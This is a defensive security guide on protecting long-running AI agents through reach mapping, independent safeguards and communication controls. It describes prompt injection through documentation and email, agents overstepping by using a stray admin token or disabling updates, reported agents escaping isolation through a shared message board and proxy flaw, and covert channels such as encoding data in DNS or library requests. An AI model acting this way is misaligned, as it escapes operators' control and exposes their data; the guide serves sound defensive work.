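# Defence in depth for long-running AI agents: separating communication, storage, stopping and checking

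## What a long-running agent is and why one safeguard is not enough

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a model that calls tools in a loop on behalf of a person. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent email, summarise what happened and save the summary in a text file. The agent searches the mailbox, opens the messages and writes the file. A long-running agent repeats this loop for hours or days, mostly with nobody watching. In that time it can send messages, write to storage that other systems read, continue when it should have stopped, and report success on work that failed. Builders can limit the damage with four kinds of separation, which apply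 to the paths agents communicate by, the storage they can reach, the mechanism that stops them and the party that checks their results.

### One task from instruction to result

Suppose 40 of a company's programs rely on an outdated payments library (a package of ready-made code). On Friday evening, an engineer asks an agent to switch all 40 to the new version, get their tests passing, and submit the changes for review by Monday morning, about 60 hours later.

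The engineer's instruction goes first to the harness, the software around the model that passes it information, carries out its tool calls and keeps its state. The harness adds the company's standing instructions (the system prompt) and a description of every available tool, then sends all of this to the model.

The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a file itself. Instead, it writes a request in a fixed format, for instance to list the files of program 1. The harness recognises the request, runs the matching tool, adds the output to the text and calls the model again. A tool is any function that the harness will run on such a request, such as reading a file, executing a command, searching the web or posting to a chat channel. The weekend's work might take several thousand of these rounds. Every action passes through the harness, so *Emerging Security Practices for AI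 Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, treats the harness as a natural point for logging and enforcement.

Commands run in a sandbox, a confined computing environment that limits what the agent's code and commands can access. In this example, the sandbox holds copies of the 40 programs and can connect to two outside machines: the server that stores the company's code and the one that supplies libraries. The model usually runs elsewhere, on its provider's computers. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises operators to keep the agent's execution, the supporting infrastructure and the model's own machines separate where they can. This separation helps protect the harness, which a test command could rewrite if both were in the same sandbox.

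The agent needs a credential to fetch code and submit changes. A credential is a secret, such as a key or token, that proves to another system that its holder has permission. The code server checks the token but cannot check why the agent is using it. If the company issued a token that opens all its repositories (where it keeps source code), the agent can write to all of them, and so can anyone who manages to steer the agent. The NCSC tells organisations to count keys, delegated permissions and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", the range of things a failure could damage.

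By Saturday noon, the work involves more text than the model can take in at once. The harness has the model write notes, such as "programs 1 to 12 done; the failing test in program 9 is unreliable, ignore it", and feeds them into later rounds. Notes or records that an agent keeps and rereads in later steps or sessions are called persistent memory.

With 28 programs left, the agent starts four sub-agents, each with its own instructions and loop, and assigns seven programs to each. The first agent sees only what they report back, and the engineer may see even less. ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre, notes in joint guidance with agencies from four other countries that operators cannot always see when an agent has started sub-agents or passed work down a chain.

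On Sunday night the agent reports that all 40 programs use the new library and all tests pass. That report is also text from the model, so a verifier still has to check whether it is true. The verifier is the person, program or model that decides whether the agent's result is acceptable.

### Three sources of harm

Suppose the company accepts the report, and by Monday afternoon its payment system is charging people the wrong amounts. This could have happened in three quite different ways.

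The note about program 9 may simply have been an unintended error. In that case, the test was failing because the new library rounds amounts differently, but the model guessed that the test was unreliable and treated that guess as fact in every later round. Language models produce plausible statements where their knowledge runs out, and in a system of several agents these statements spread. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe a case in which a small flaw in coordination makes agents replan repeatedly and hand each other ambiguous subtasks, until the load causes partial failures. Some agents then fill the gaps with invented output, which agents further along accept as true. Vague instructions make such errors more likely. According to the summary of the NCSC's advice in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, agents can pursue a goal in unwanted ways if its owner has not defined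 the goal, or the acceptable means, clearly enough.

Another possibility is that somebody outside the company wanted the payments to break. The new library's documentation contained a sentence telling AI agents to switch off the check on payment amounts "for compatibility", and the agent did so. Prompt injection is text in material the agent reads that it wrongly treats as instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an attacker often needs no deep knowledge of the system. Prompt injection is hard to eliminate because agents have to take some direction from what they read. The honest parts of the same documentation page are also meant to change what the agent does next. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish a harmful injection from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how far it moves the task, and they find that present agents have no dependable way of establishing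 where text came from.

Injected text does the most damage to confidentiality when one agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. The Frontier Model Forum reports that practitioners call this combination the "lethal trifecta". In its example, a stranger sends a message with hidden instructions to an email assistant, which then collects sensitive mail from the inbox and forwards it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft but makes the agent less useful. It also does little to prevent other kinds of harm. An agent with no external connection could still switch off a check on payment amounts.

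The remaining possibility is that the agent exceeds its task to reach its goal, without any attacker or misunderstanding. Program 31 depends on a change that the agent has no permission to approve. The agent was told to get the tests passing, so when it finds an administrator's token in an old configuration file, it uses the token to approve the change itself. ASD's ACSC and its partners give the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which disables security updates because they require reboots.

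Such behaviour has also occurred in practice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that risks around autonomy and deception had shown up in the real world, without specific prompting, more clearly than it had seen before. But this happened during cyber tests, with the model providers' protective filters switched off. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so no model broke out of a sandbox, and it saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated communicated through a shared service and reached outside systems, as Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The press often calls such agents "rogue". In TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, Bernard Montel of the security company Tenable calls the word "a dangerous way of deflecting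 blame". He has a point for anyone building a system, because in the example a person left the administrator's token in the file.

It helps to distinguish the three sources because a safeguard against one can be useless against another. Clearer instructions reduce error, and probably some overreach, but they don't stop an attacker's text from reaching the agent. A filter that scans for hostile text will find none if the agent came across the token by itself. An agent that exceeds its task may also get around technical controls, since the NCSC warns that agents can potentially discover weaknesses in them. But mistaken, hijacked and overzealous agents all act through the same tools with the same credentials, so limits on those tools and credentials apply whatever the cause. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection attack with limited effect on a tightly sandboxed agent could lead to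 stolen data or unauthorised changes if the agent had broad access to files and stored credentials.

### What long duration adds

All of this can happen in a two-minute job, but a sixty-hour run makes it worse in a few ways, starting with what the agent accumulates. By Sunday the system contains notes, half-finished files, downloaded packages and permissions left over from earlier work, and later rounds build on all of it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that if corrupt information enters persistent memory, the agent can keep acting on a false premise long after the original source is gone. Injected text can also stay in memory, pass between agents and resurface in a later round. An investigator who looks into a bad action on Sunday may then find nothing hostile in what the agent read that day.

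Permissions also become outdated as an agent runs. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe systems that check an agent's permissions only at startup, which lets an attacker exploit an "allow" decision that should no longer apply. Checking once at the start is nearly as good as checking every action if the job takes two minutes, but not if it runs for a weekend.

Long duration also means more attempts. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model acting as gatekeeper that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time, and note that the remaining 1% can be exploited. A short job may never encounter that 1%, but an agent with thousands of rounds ahead of it can rephrase a refused request, switch tools and keep trying. The agent need not be malicious to do this, since persistence after failure is most of what makes a long-running agent useful. Because the same prompt can produce different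 outputs on different occasions, one refusal is weak evidence that the gatekeeper will refuse the same request later. Over more rounds, the agent reads more pages and is more likely to come across instructions someone has hidden in them.

People also check long-running agents less often. *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* (Heaton, 2026) summarises the NCSC's levels of oversight as a range from agents that only make suggestions, through agents that need a person to approve every step, to agents that act entirely alone. An agent that runs for several thousand rounds over a weekend ends up acting alone, even if nobody chose that, because nobody will approve each step. Even a conscientious operator has difficulty keeping up, because agents can act faster than people can monitor them and leave logs that the joint guidance describes as large, repetitive and loosely structured.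 The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that approval prompts may create only the illusion of oversight when users ignore them or click through.

Automated monitoring helps, but not from the first day. Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, recommend collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect abnormal behaviour. They also recommend starting with the highest-risk agents, and Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control* concludes that those agents will be running while the data is collected, before the rules are tuned.

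### Defence in depth and independent failure

Defence in depth means placing several safeguards between an agent and a harm, so that no single failure lets the harm through. To apply this to agents, the joint guidance recommends overlapping layers of control, controls at every point where information enters or leaves the system, and separate agents for separate functions, with strict boundaries at each handoff.

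Christodorescu and colleagues explain what is wrong with relying only on the most tempting safeguard, which is to train or instruct the model never to do a certain thing. Computer security traditionally builds on a trusted computing base, a small part of the system that attackers cannot influence and that behaves the same way every time. For example, a hardware setting can mark a region of memory as data, and the processor will then never execute anything stored there. A model trained never to do X will avoid it only with some probability, which depends on the input and the surrounding context. Nobody can formally prove that the model will always enforce a policy. Attackers can exploit the exceptions, and because models represent text as points in a continuous space, they can search efficiently for inputs that look harmless but cause violations. Christodorescu and colleagues conclude that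 provable defences on such a foundation are challenging and "perhaps impossible".

Practitioners have reached the same conclusion with less theory. Rittenhouse and Johnson, as quoted by Help Net Security, write that "the model is never the control." They would put the decisive check at the tool call, with a policy that refuses every call not expressly permitted. AWS's *Design principles* also advises builders to treat memory reads, tool output and messages from other agents as untrusted input.

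Fixed rules outside the model have problems of their own. Someone has to write them, but an agent's task may not exist until a user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing code, saying that the work is done. The agent should be allowed only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right permission changes, and by then the agent has untrusted text in its context that could influence any attempt to work out the new one. Rules can also be written at the wrong level. A policy about mouse clicks is useless to a browser agent's owner, who cares what a click does. The Frontier Model Forum thinks fixed rules alone may not balance security and usefulness acceptably, and suggests adding classifiers, which are models trained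 to flag attacks. Classifiers lower an attacker's success rate but don't guarantee that an attack will fail. A real system will probably contain both kinds of control, which is workable as long as its owner knows which controls are fixed rules and which are classifiers.

Layers only help if they fail independently. Suppose the company in the example has three safeguards to keep its source code from leaking: a line in the system prompt, a second model that screens each tool call, and a network rule that limits the sandbox to two outside servers. If the screening model is a copy of the agent's model and reads the same poisoned page, text that fools one will quite likely fool the other. If the network rule is stored in one of the company's repositories, the agent can change it with its overly broad token. An attacker might then need to get past only one of the three layers. Engineers call this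 a common-cause failure, meaning one fault that defeats several safeguards at once.

The joint guidance contains a good example of one compromised identity defeating both access control and monitoring, although it presents the example as a problem of privilege. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits that access, and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Monitoring should catch this, but the payments go out under the agent's trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and detection comes late.

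The same weakness affects the ways of stopping and checking an agent. A stop signal sent as a message fails once the agent no longer reads its messages. A verifier that sees only the agent's account of the tests will pass the mistaken note about program 9. A builder can estimate how much protection is lost when safeguards share dependencies only after mapping what each safeguard depends on.

### The published guidance and its standing

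Five pieces of guidance are relevant to these questions, and none is law. The main one is the joint guidance by six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The edition on New Zealand's site is NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026).

| Guidance | Date | Written for | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance of six agencies, on the site of NCSC-NZ | 1 May 2026 | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Recommendations |
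| Brief by the Frontier Model Forum | 3 June 2026 | Developers, deployers and users of agents | An industry body's preliminary overview |
| UK NCSC interim advice, via Infosecurity Magazine | 20 August 2026 | Designers and operators of agent systems | Blog post, pending formal guidance |
| SANS and AWS guidance, via Help Net Security | September 2026 | Companies with agents running or in development | Practitioners' advice, partly from a vendor |
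| Design principles by AWS | Undated | Teams building agents | A vendor's own guidance |

The NCSC wrote its post for organisations of every size and for the public sector, according to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them*. It is also the text most likely to change, because the agency is writing the formal version with partners and, as DIGIT reported, expects effective practice to shift as evidence comes in. AWS sells cloud services on which customers run agents, so it has plenty of relevant experience but also a commercial interest in concluding that good controls make agents safe to deploy.

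Both documents draw on general frameworks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Frontier Model Forum lists the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and the control catalogue SP 800-53, among others, as still relevant to the infrastructure beneath an agent. The joint guidance refers readers to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and its work on zero trust, an approach that does not trust a system just because it is inside the network. Neither document treats these frameworks as sufficient. The Forum says agents pose challenges that the designers of existing cybersecurity frameworks did not have in mind, and the six agencies call the relevant standards immature. Evidence that a supplier's agent platform follows SP 800-53 is therefore useful for assessing its servers, but of little help in assessing the agent itself.

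The joint guidance advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks and never to grant them broad or unrestricted access, which is much stricter than current practice. The UK's NCSC added in a later summary that an agent whose actions an organisation cannot understand, monitor or contain is "not ready for deployment" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). Yet the joint guidance opens by noting that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence, and it later recommends approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if everyone kept to low-risk ones. The agencies seem to have expected that many readers would not follow their main recommendation.

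Some organisations evidently already use long-running agents for sensitive tasks. Rittenhouse and Johnson address companies whose agents complete multistep work without pausing for approval and can make mistakes that reach production data. Help Net Security cites McKinsey figures that put AI adoption at 80% of organisations and AI governance at 10%, but these cover all kinds of AI, so they indicate a gap without measuring it for agents. TechRadar reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity tied to its agents. The UK also plans to use agents for the sensitive task of defending the country's networks, in a national-scale system called Cyber Shield, according to ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense*.

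The NCSC's answer is to grade individual actions by risk and automate the safest first, often those that advise a person without changing the system. Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, acknowledged to ITPro that more research is needed on how to prove that an action labelled low-risk really is. For now, someone has to judge. For an agent that runs all weekend, that judgement has to cover everything the agent can reach in 60 hours, which is usually much more than the task requires.

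## Mapping what the agent can reach and where safeguards depend on each other

A reach map lists everything an agent can affect, directly or through another system. Suppose a company sets 20 coding agents to update its software dependencies, the outside libraries that its programs rely on, over 72 hours. Each agent has its own sandbox and its own programs to update, and the company intends each to work alone. If each agent acts once every 20 seconds, it takes 12,960 actions and the group takes 259,200. People will read only a small fraction of these, so the company needs to know beforehand what the agents could affect.

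### Drawing the map

The builder works from the live settings of each system, because design documents record only what somebody meant to permit.

1. List every agent, service, store, credential and person involved. Services include the harness and the machines it runs on. People include administrators and anyone who acts on what the agents write.
2. Mark what each agent and service can read, write, run or stop. Mark also any service it can only send requests to, since a flaw in that service might give it more.
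3. Take one agent and follow its permissions outwards. If it can read a credential, add everything the credential opens. If it can write a file that another system runs, add everything that system can reach. Repeat until a full pass adds nothing new.
4. Compare the result with what the task needs, and remove the excess.

A builder who stops after step 2 gets a map that makes the system look safer than it is. SpecterOps, which sells mapping software, calls this kind of map an access graph in *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025). An access graph might record that Bob can read a repository. If that repository contains a key to his company's cloud account, Bob can also act in that account, and an attack graph includes this further step.

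For the 20 agents, step 2 might produce these entries:

| Service or store | What each agent can do | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Its own branches (working copies of code) | Read and write | The build server runs any test script in a branch |
| Build server, which compiles and tests code | Start a test run | Test scripts can use the server's token for publishing packages |
| Package proxy, which supplies libraries | Request a library | The proxy fetches it from the internet |
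| Build cache, a store of ready-compiled parts | Read and write | The other 19 agents read the same cache |
| Issue tracker | Read and comment | Engineers act on the comments |

Each permission is sensible for an agent that updates libraries, and none of them on its own lets an agent publish software to customers. But agent 7 can write a test script, the build server will run it, and the script can use the publishing token, so agent 7 can publish to every customer.

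The package proxy creates an indirect path, a route to a forbidden destination through a permitted service. Dubach's summary, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, says that agents in the July 2026 OpenAI incident got outside their test environment through a weakness in such a proxy. A map showing only granted permissions would not have shown this route, so step 2 includes services that an agent can only send requests to. Closing such a route is a job for network controls.

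### One store, 190 pairs

The company has blocked direct connections between its 20 agents, but every agent can read from and write to the build cache, so all 190 pairs of agents (20 × 19 ÷ 2) can still exchange information. If agent 3 saves a faulty or poisoned file there, the other 19 can pick it up. An auditor who inspects the sandboxes one by one will miss this shared path.

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of agents. If each of the 20 starts three sub-agents with the same access, there are 80 agents and 3,160 pairs, still connected by one store. Cutting them all off takes only one change, because a store that agents can write to but not read from connects no pair. (Agents that need to read it require a divided store instead.)

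OpenAI's incident involved many more agents. Greenblatt's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes using one unsanctioned message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Separate sandboxes did not stop the agents from communicating, though most of the roughly 719,000 possible pairs probably never exchanged anything. OpenAI also acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure.

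The map is out of date as soon as someone connects a new tool. Larry Kovalsky of Netskope, a security vendor, uses the term "authority drift" for access that grows beyond what anyone approved. It happens when an agent inherits the access of a system it connects to, or when someone grants broad access because it is quicker to set up. He cites a Netskope-sponsored survey from May 2026, in which only 24% of 275 US federal IT and security leaders reported high or complete visibility into the channel through which agents act.

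The joint guidance only makes recommendations, although Kovalsky also says it creates a federal requirement to inventory everything an agent can reach. Its closest recommendation is narrower. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to keep a trusted registry of agents, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and refuse access to any agent or key not in it. For a 72-hour run, that comparison should happen at least every few hours. It would catch the 60 unexpected sub-agents but not a new permission given to one of the original 20, so the builder has to repeat step 3 whenever a tool or credential changes.

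### The Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers used stolen credentials belonging to Drift, an AI chat agent made by Salesloft, to copy data from customers' systems. The AI model played no known part in the theft, but the case shows how much access a website chatbot's credentials can give.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used the Drift chatbot to let website visitors contact it. The chatbot connected to Salesforce, where Cloudflare kept its customer records, through an OAuth token, a credential that lets one service act inside another without a password. A contact chatbot presumably has to create a record and perhaps look one up. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the stolen token also allowed its holder to list every type of record and export the text of customers' support cases in bulk.

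The attacker first logged in on 12 August and spent much of the next few days studying how the records were organised. They also looked up the system's request limits, which Cloudflare thinks helped them avoid detection. On 17 August they exported the case text in three minutes and 22 seconds, then deleted the export job to hide it. Salesloft revoked the tokens on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the problem three days later. An hourly review of the logs would have come too late to stop the export. An agent that acts every 20 seconds would take about ten actions in the same time.

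The attackers could reach beyond Salesforce because customers had pasted passwords and keys into support messages. Cloudflare found 104 of its own API tokens (keys that programs use to access its service) in the stolen text. It saw no suspicious use of them and replaced them all. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the attackers mainly wanted credentials like these, including keys to cloud accounts. In step 3 of the map, a store of free text therefore counts as a possible store of credentials.

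Even the investigators did not know the attack's full reach at first. On 26 August, Larsen and colleagues relayed Salesloft's view that customers without the Salesforce connection were unaffected. Two days later they reported that the attackers had also used Drift's tokens for email, and they advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Google's threat researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

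The attackers had started several steps earlier. Salesloft said in a statement, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, that they had access to its account on GitHub, a service for storing code, between March and June 2025. They later entered Drift's environment on Amazon's cloud and took the customers' tokens from there. SpecterOps thinks they got from GitHub to Amazon using keys stored in the code, though it acknowledges that parts of its reconstruction are speculation. If so, anyone at Salesloft who could read a particular repository could have reached the support records of hundreds of other companies in several steps. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* describes attackers stealing tokens from another supplier, Gainsight, and reusing them, starting in late October 2025.

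Okta, which sells identity software, was also a Drift customer, and someone tried to use a stolen token to reach its Salesforce records. The attempt failed because Okta accepted connections only from listed network addresses, as Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains. Stealing the token gave the attackers no control over that list, so one theft did not defeat both safeguards. The safeguards were still not completely independent, because Drift's own servers presumably had to be on the list, and attackers who sent requests from inside Drift's environment might have got through. Okta also notes that many online services don't offer this restriction.

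### The arithmetic of layers

The figures in this part are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for agents. Suppose the company has four safeguards, and each fails in 5% of serious attempts to get past it. If the failures are independent, all four fail together in 0.05⁴ of attempts, or 1 in 160,000. Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that defeats all four at once. That cause alone occurs in 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5% of attempts, or 1 in 200. All four safeguards now fail together about 800 times as often, although each would still fail 5% of the time when tested separately.

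This calculation is the beta-factor model, which reliability engineers use for equipment such as the backup pumps in a nuclear plant. Let p be the probability that one safeguard fails, β (beta) the share of its failures that come from a common cause, and n the number of safeguards. The probability that all of them fail is then approximately

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

Extra safeguards shrink only the second term. With p at 5%:

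| Number of safeguards | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 400 | about 1 in 142 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | about 1 in 196 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | about 1 in 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.2 million | about 1 in 200 |

A company that already has three such safeguards gains almost nothing from a fourth. It would do better to look for the shared cause of their failures, because cutting β from 10% to 1% lowers the chance that an attempt gets past four safeguards to about 1 in 2,000. If one in every 10,000 of the group's actions were a serious attempt, there would be about 26 attempts in a 72-hour run. The chance that at least one gets through would be about 1 in 6,000 if the safeguards were independent and about 12% with a β of 10%.

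The model assumes that a common cause defeats every safeguard, whereas a real fault might defeat two of the four. Engineers have more detailed models for this, but those models need more data. Engineers can draw on decades of failure records for pumps and valves. For the safeguards around agents, β is a guess, and it is mainly useful for showing how sensitive the result is to its value.

The model also treats failures as random, which is a bigger problem. An attacker who learns that one password controls all four safeguards will target that password, regardless of what share of past failures it caused. Attackers can also search for the rare errors of the gatekeeper model that Christodorescu and colleagues imagined. Repeated attempts are not independent either when the cause is a persistent fault. If a configuration file contains a mistake, a route that worked once will work every time.

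Even if the safeguards are fully independent, an attacker who can defeat them one at a time has a much easier task than the odds of 1 in 160,000 would imply. At a 5% success rate, each safeguard takes 20 attempts on average, so an attacker who keeps every success while working on the next safeguard needs about 80 attempts in total. One agent in the example could make that many in under half an hour by retrying whatever failed. The odds of 1 in 160,000 apply only when every attempt has to beat all four safeguards afresh. To get close to those odds, the company needs alarms that react to the first few failures and a response that restores any safeguard the agent has already got past.

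### Finding the shared causes

The builder can find likely common causes by listing what each safeguard depends on. Suppose the 20 agents have these four:

| Safeguard | Who can change it | Where it runs | Where its settings are | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network rule | Platform administrator | Host A | Shared configuration file | Destination address |
| Filter on tool calls | Platform administrator | Host A | Shared configuration file | Text of the call |
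| Limit on time and actions | Platform administrator | Host A | Its own file | The harness's log |
| Model that reviews finished changes | Engineering lead | Model provider's computers | Shared configuration file | The change and the agent's summary |

Any entry that appears twice in a column is a possible shared point of failure. Here, one administrator account controls three safeguards, so a single stolen password could switch off all three. They also run on one host, so they can fail together even without an attacker. If three days of builds fill the host's disk, the harness can no longer write its log, and the limit on actions has no new entries to count. The filter may also crash, and if the programmer wrote the harness to carry on when the filter doesn't answer, every tool call then goes through.

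One mistyped line in the shared configuration file could weaken the network rule, the filter and the reviewing model at once. The table has no column for which model the reviewer uses. If the same model wrote the changes, the reviewer may well make the same errors.

The builder then compares this table with the reach map to check that no agent can reach anything a safeguard depends on. SpecterOps calls the underlying rule the clean source principle, which requires every dependency to be at least as trustworthy as the thing it protects. In the example, the configuration file fails this test if it is in a repository that one of the agents is updating. The harness's log fails if an agent can edit it. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs, and using several independent monitoring systems to compare what agents report with system logs.

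Some shared dependencies will remain. All four safeguards may need the company's login system, and a small company may have only one person who can administer any of this. The builder should write down each remaining dependency and what would happen if it failed, including whether the agents would stop or continue. Okta put significant effort into its address restrictions for Salesforce because the application was critical and supported them. A builder can likewise start with the dependencies whose failure would do the most harm, where the supplier allows a change. Some fixes are also quick. Moving the limit on actions to a second host, under a different account, might take an afternoon.

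### How much separation a task deserves

Separation costs money and slows the work, so a company cannot apply the strictest version to everything. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, but they do not provide a scale. Impact and reversibility are the better starting points, because people know least about likelihood and, as the arithmetic shows, one overlooked dependency can make an estimate of it wrong by a factor of 800. A likelihood estimate can help a company decide which weakness to fix first, but a low one is a poor reason to relax the controls on an irreversible action.

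An action is reversible if the company can restore the earlier state at acceptable cost and would notice the need in time. Restoring a deleted file from a backup meets that test only while the backup still exists. Disclosure never meets it. Applied to the 20 agents, this gives:

| Action | Impact | Can the company undo it? | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a branch that nobody has merged | Low | Yes, by deleting the branch | Separate identity and workspace for each agent, and logs that agents cannot change |
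| Merge an update into an internal tool | Moderate | Yes, if it keeps the old version | The same, plus a stop control and a checker on another host and under another account |
| Publish a package to customers | High | Only partly, once customers install it | The same, plus a person's approval for each release and a publishing token out of the agents' reach |
| Send source code outside the company | High | No | No available path |

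The separate identities in the first row are standard advice. AWS recommends them because they limit what any single agent or compromised session can reach. They also let the company cut off agent 7 without stopping the other 19.

The joint guidance suggests approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Three approvals from copies of one model give much less protection than three independent ones, for the same reason that the fourth safeguard in the arithmetic added almost nothing. A company that relies on this method should at least use different models and give each its own view of the evidence. The guidance also says that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval, which is sounder advice.

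A job's class depends on the worst action its agents can take, whatever the task description says. Judged only by its task of answering website visitors, which sounds low-risk, Drift would have needed little separation. In the first mapping, the 20 agents that update libraries can publish to customers and possibly send code to the internet. This puts their job in the highest class, although updating libraries sounds just as routine.

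Limiting what agents can reach often takes less work than separating the safeguards enough to match that reach. The company could move the publishing token to a machine that never runs code from the agents' branches. Agents could then no longer publish by themselves, and nobody would have to watch the build server all weekend for attempts to do so. The route through the package proxy would still be open, and the company should close it before the agents start because it cannot recall leaked source code.

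## Separating the paths by which agents communicate

The 20 agents in the example can pass information to the internet, to each other and to the company's staff by more routes than anyone intended. Computer scientists have worked on a version of this problem for half a century. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The confinement problem is how to stop the program from passing that data to the program's owner. The customer will generally see no sign of a leak, whereas a miscalculation at least leaves wrong outputs as evidence.

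Lampson sorted possible leaks into three kinds of channel. A storage channel is anything the program can write and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. A legitimate channel is an output the program has to produce anyway. His example is the bill for the program's services. The owner must receive a copy, and the program could hide data in the amount. A covert channel is a side effect that nobody designed to carry information. For instance, a program can alternate between heavy and light use of a computer, and another program on the same machine can read the pattern from changes in its own speed.

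The 20 agents have all three kinds of path. Their shared build cache is a storage path, their requests for libraries are a legitimate path, and they have a covert path because each can slow down the build server for the others.

Total isolation would close every channel, but Lampson thought it impractical because a useful program has to call other programs. He proposed two less restrictive rules. The first, transitivity, requires that any untrusted program called by a confined program also be confined. The build server runs whatever test scripts the agents write, so it needs the same limits as their sandboxes. The second, masking, requires that the customer, not the program, determine what goes into the legitimate and covert channels.

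Suppose the package proxy offers 256 libraries and fetches each one from the internet when an agent asks for it. An outsider who can watch these fetches learns which library the agent chose, or 8 bits of information per request (2⁸ = 256). An agent could therefore reveal a 256-bit secret key in 32 ordinary-looking requests. If the proxy instead masks the agents' choices by downloading all 256 libraries every night, whatever they ask for, the outsider learns nothing from the pattern of fetches.

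Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 comment that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels seemed to carry an unreasonable performance penalty. Most builders should therefore deal with storage and legitimate channels first. In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, the agents used a message board, which is one of the simplest kinds of storage channel. Covert channels deserve attention when a leak of a few hundred bits would matter, and control SC-31 in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue covers how to analyse them.

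Lampson was concerned with information going out. An agent's channels also bring in text that can change what it does, so a builder has to control both directions. The controls depend on whether the agent is communicating with an outside system, another agent, the model service or an operator.

### Outside systems

Telling an agent where it may go does not restrict its network access. In the AISI cyber tests, the task prompt listed the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but the internet connection stayed open so that the agents could download tools. According to OpenAI, AISI identified 19 events, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model.

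A builder should start with a rule that blocks every network connection by default, enforced on equipment that the agent cannot configure. Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the agency recommends denying network access by default where possible. SP 800-53 includes the same rule as an enhancement to SC-7, its boundary protection control. The rule must also cover DNS lookups, which turn a site's name into a network address, because an agent can hide data in the names it looks up.

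The builder then lists the destinations that the task requires. For the 20 agents, these are the code server, the package proxy, the build server and the issue tracker. Each entry should have an owner and an end date, or the list will only grow. A list of addresses is a crude control because it doesn't limit what an agent does at a permitted address. Permission to reach a file-sharing site usually covers everybody's accounts there, including an attacker's. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, where an injected prompt can still cause the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

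A proxy that can interpret the service's requests can apply a narrower rule, checking the operation, the account and the amount of data in each one. For the code server, it could let agent 7 read its assigned programs and write to its own branches, and refuse everything else. Turner adds that such proxies can hold communications outside the agreed boundaries for manual approval. They can also insert the credential into a request after it leaves the sandbox, so the agent never has the credential. The Frontier Model Forum describes link checks that stop browsing agents from automatically opening addresses that are not already publicly indexed, because an attacker can get an agent to put private data into a made-up address.

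These proxies create a new risk. One machine now holds the credentials of all 20 agents and reads their traffic, so it should run nothing but the proxies.

A person can approve individual requests only if they are rare. ASD's ACSC and its partners include outbound network traffic among the actions that may need human review. If 1% of the group's 259,200 actions needed review, someone would have to decide 2,592 requests in 72 hours, or one every 100 seconds. It makes more sense for a person to approve changes to the list of destinations and for the proxy to apply the list.

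Closing indirect paths takes longest. The builder checks whether each permitted service can make requests on an agent's behalf, run anything the agent writes, or let outsiders read what the agent puts there. For the 20 agents, the company can limit the package proxy to serving its nightly copies and can block the build server's own internet access. If the issue tracker emails comments to people outside the company, the company should turn off those emails for issues that agents can edit.

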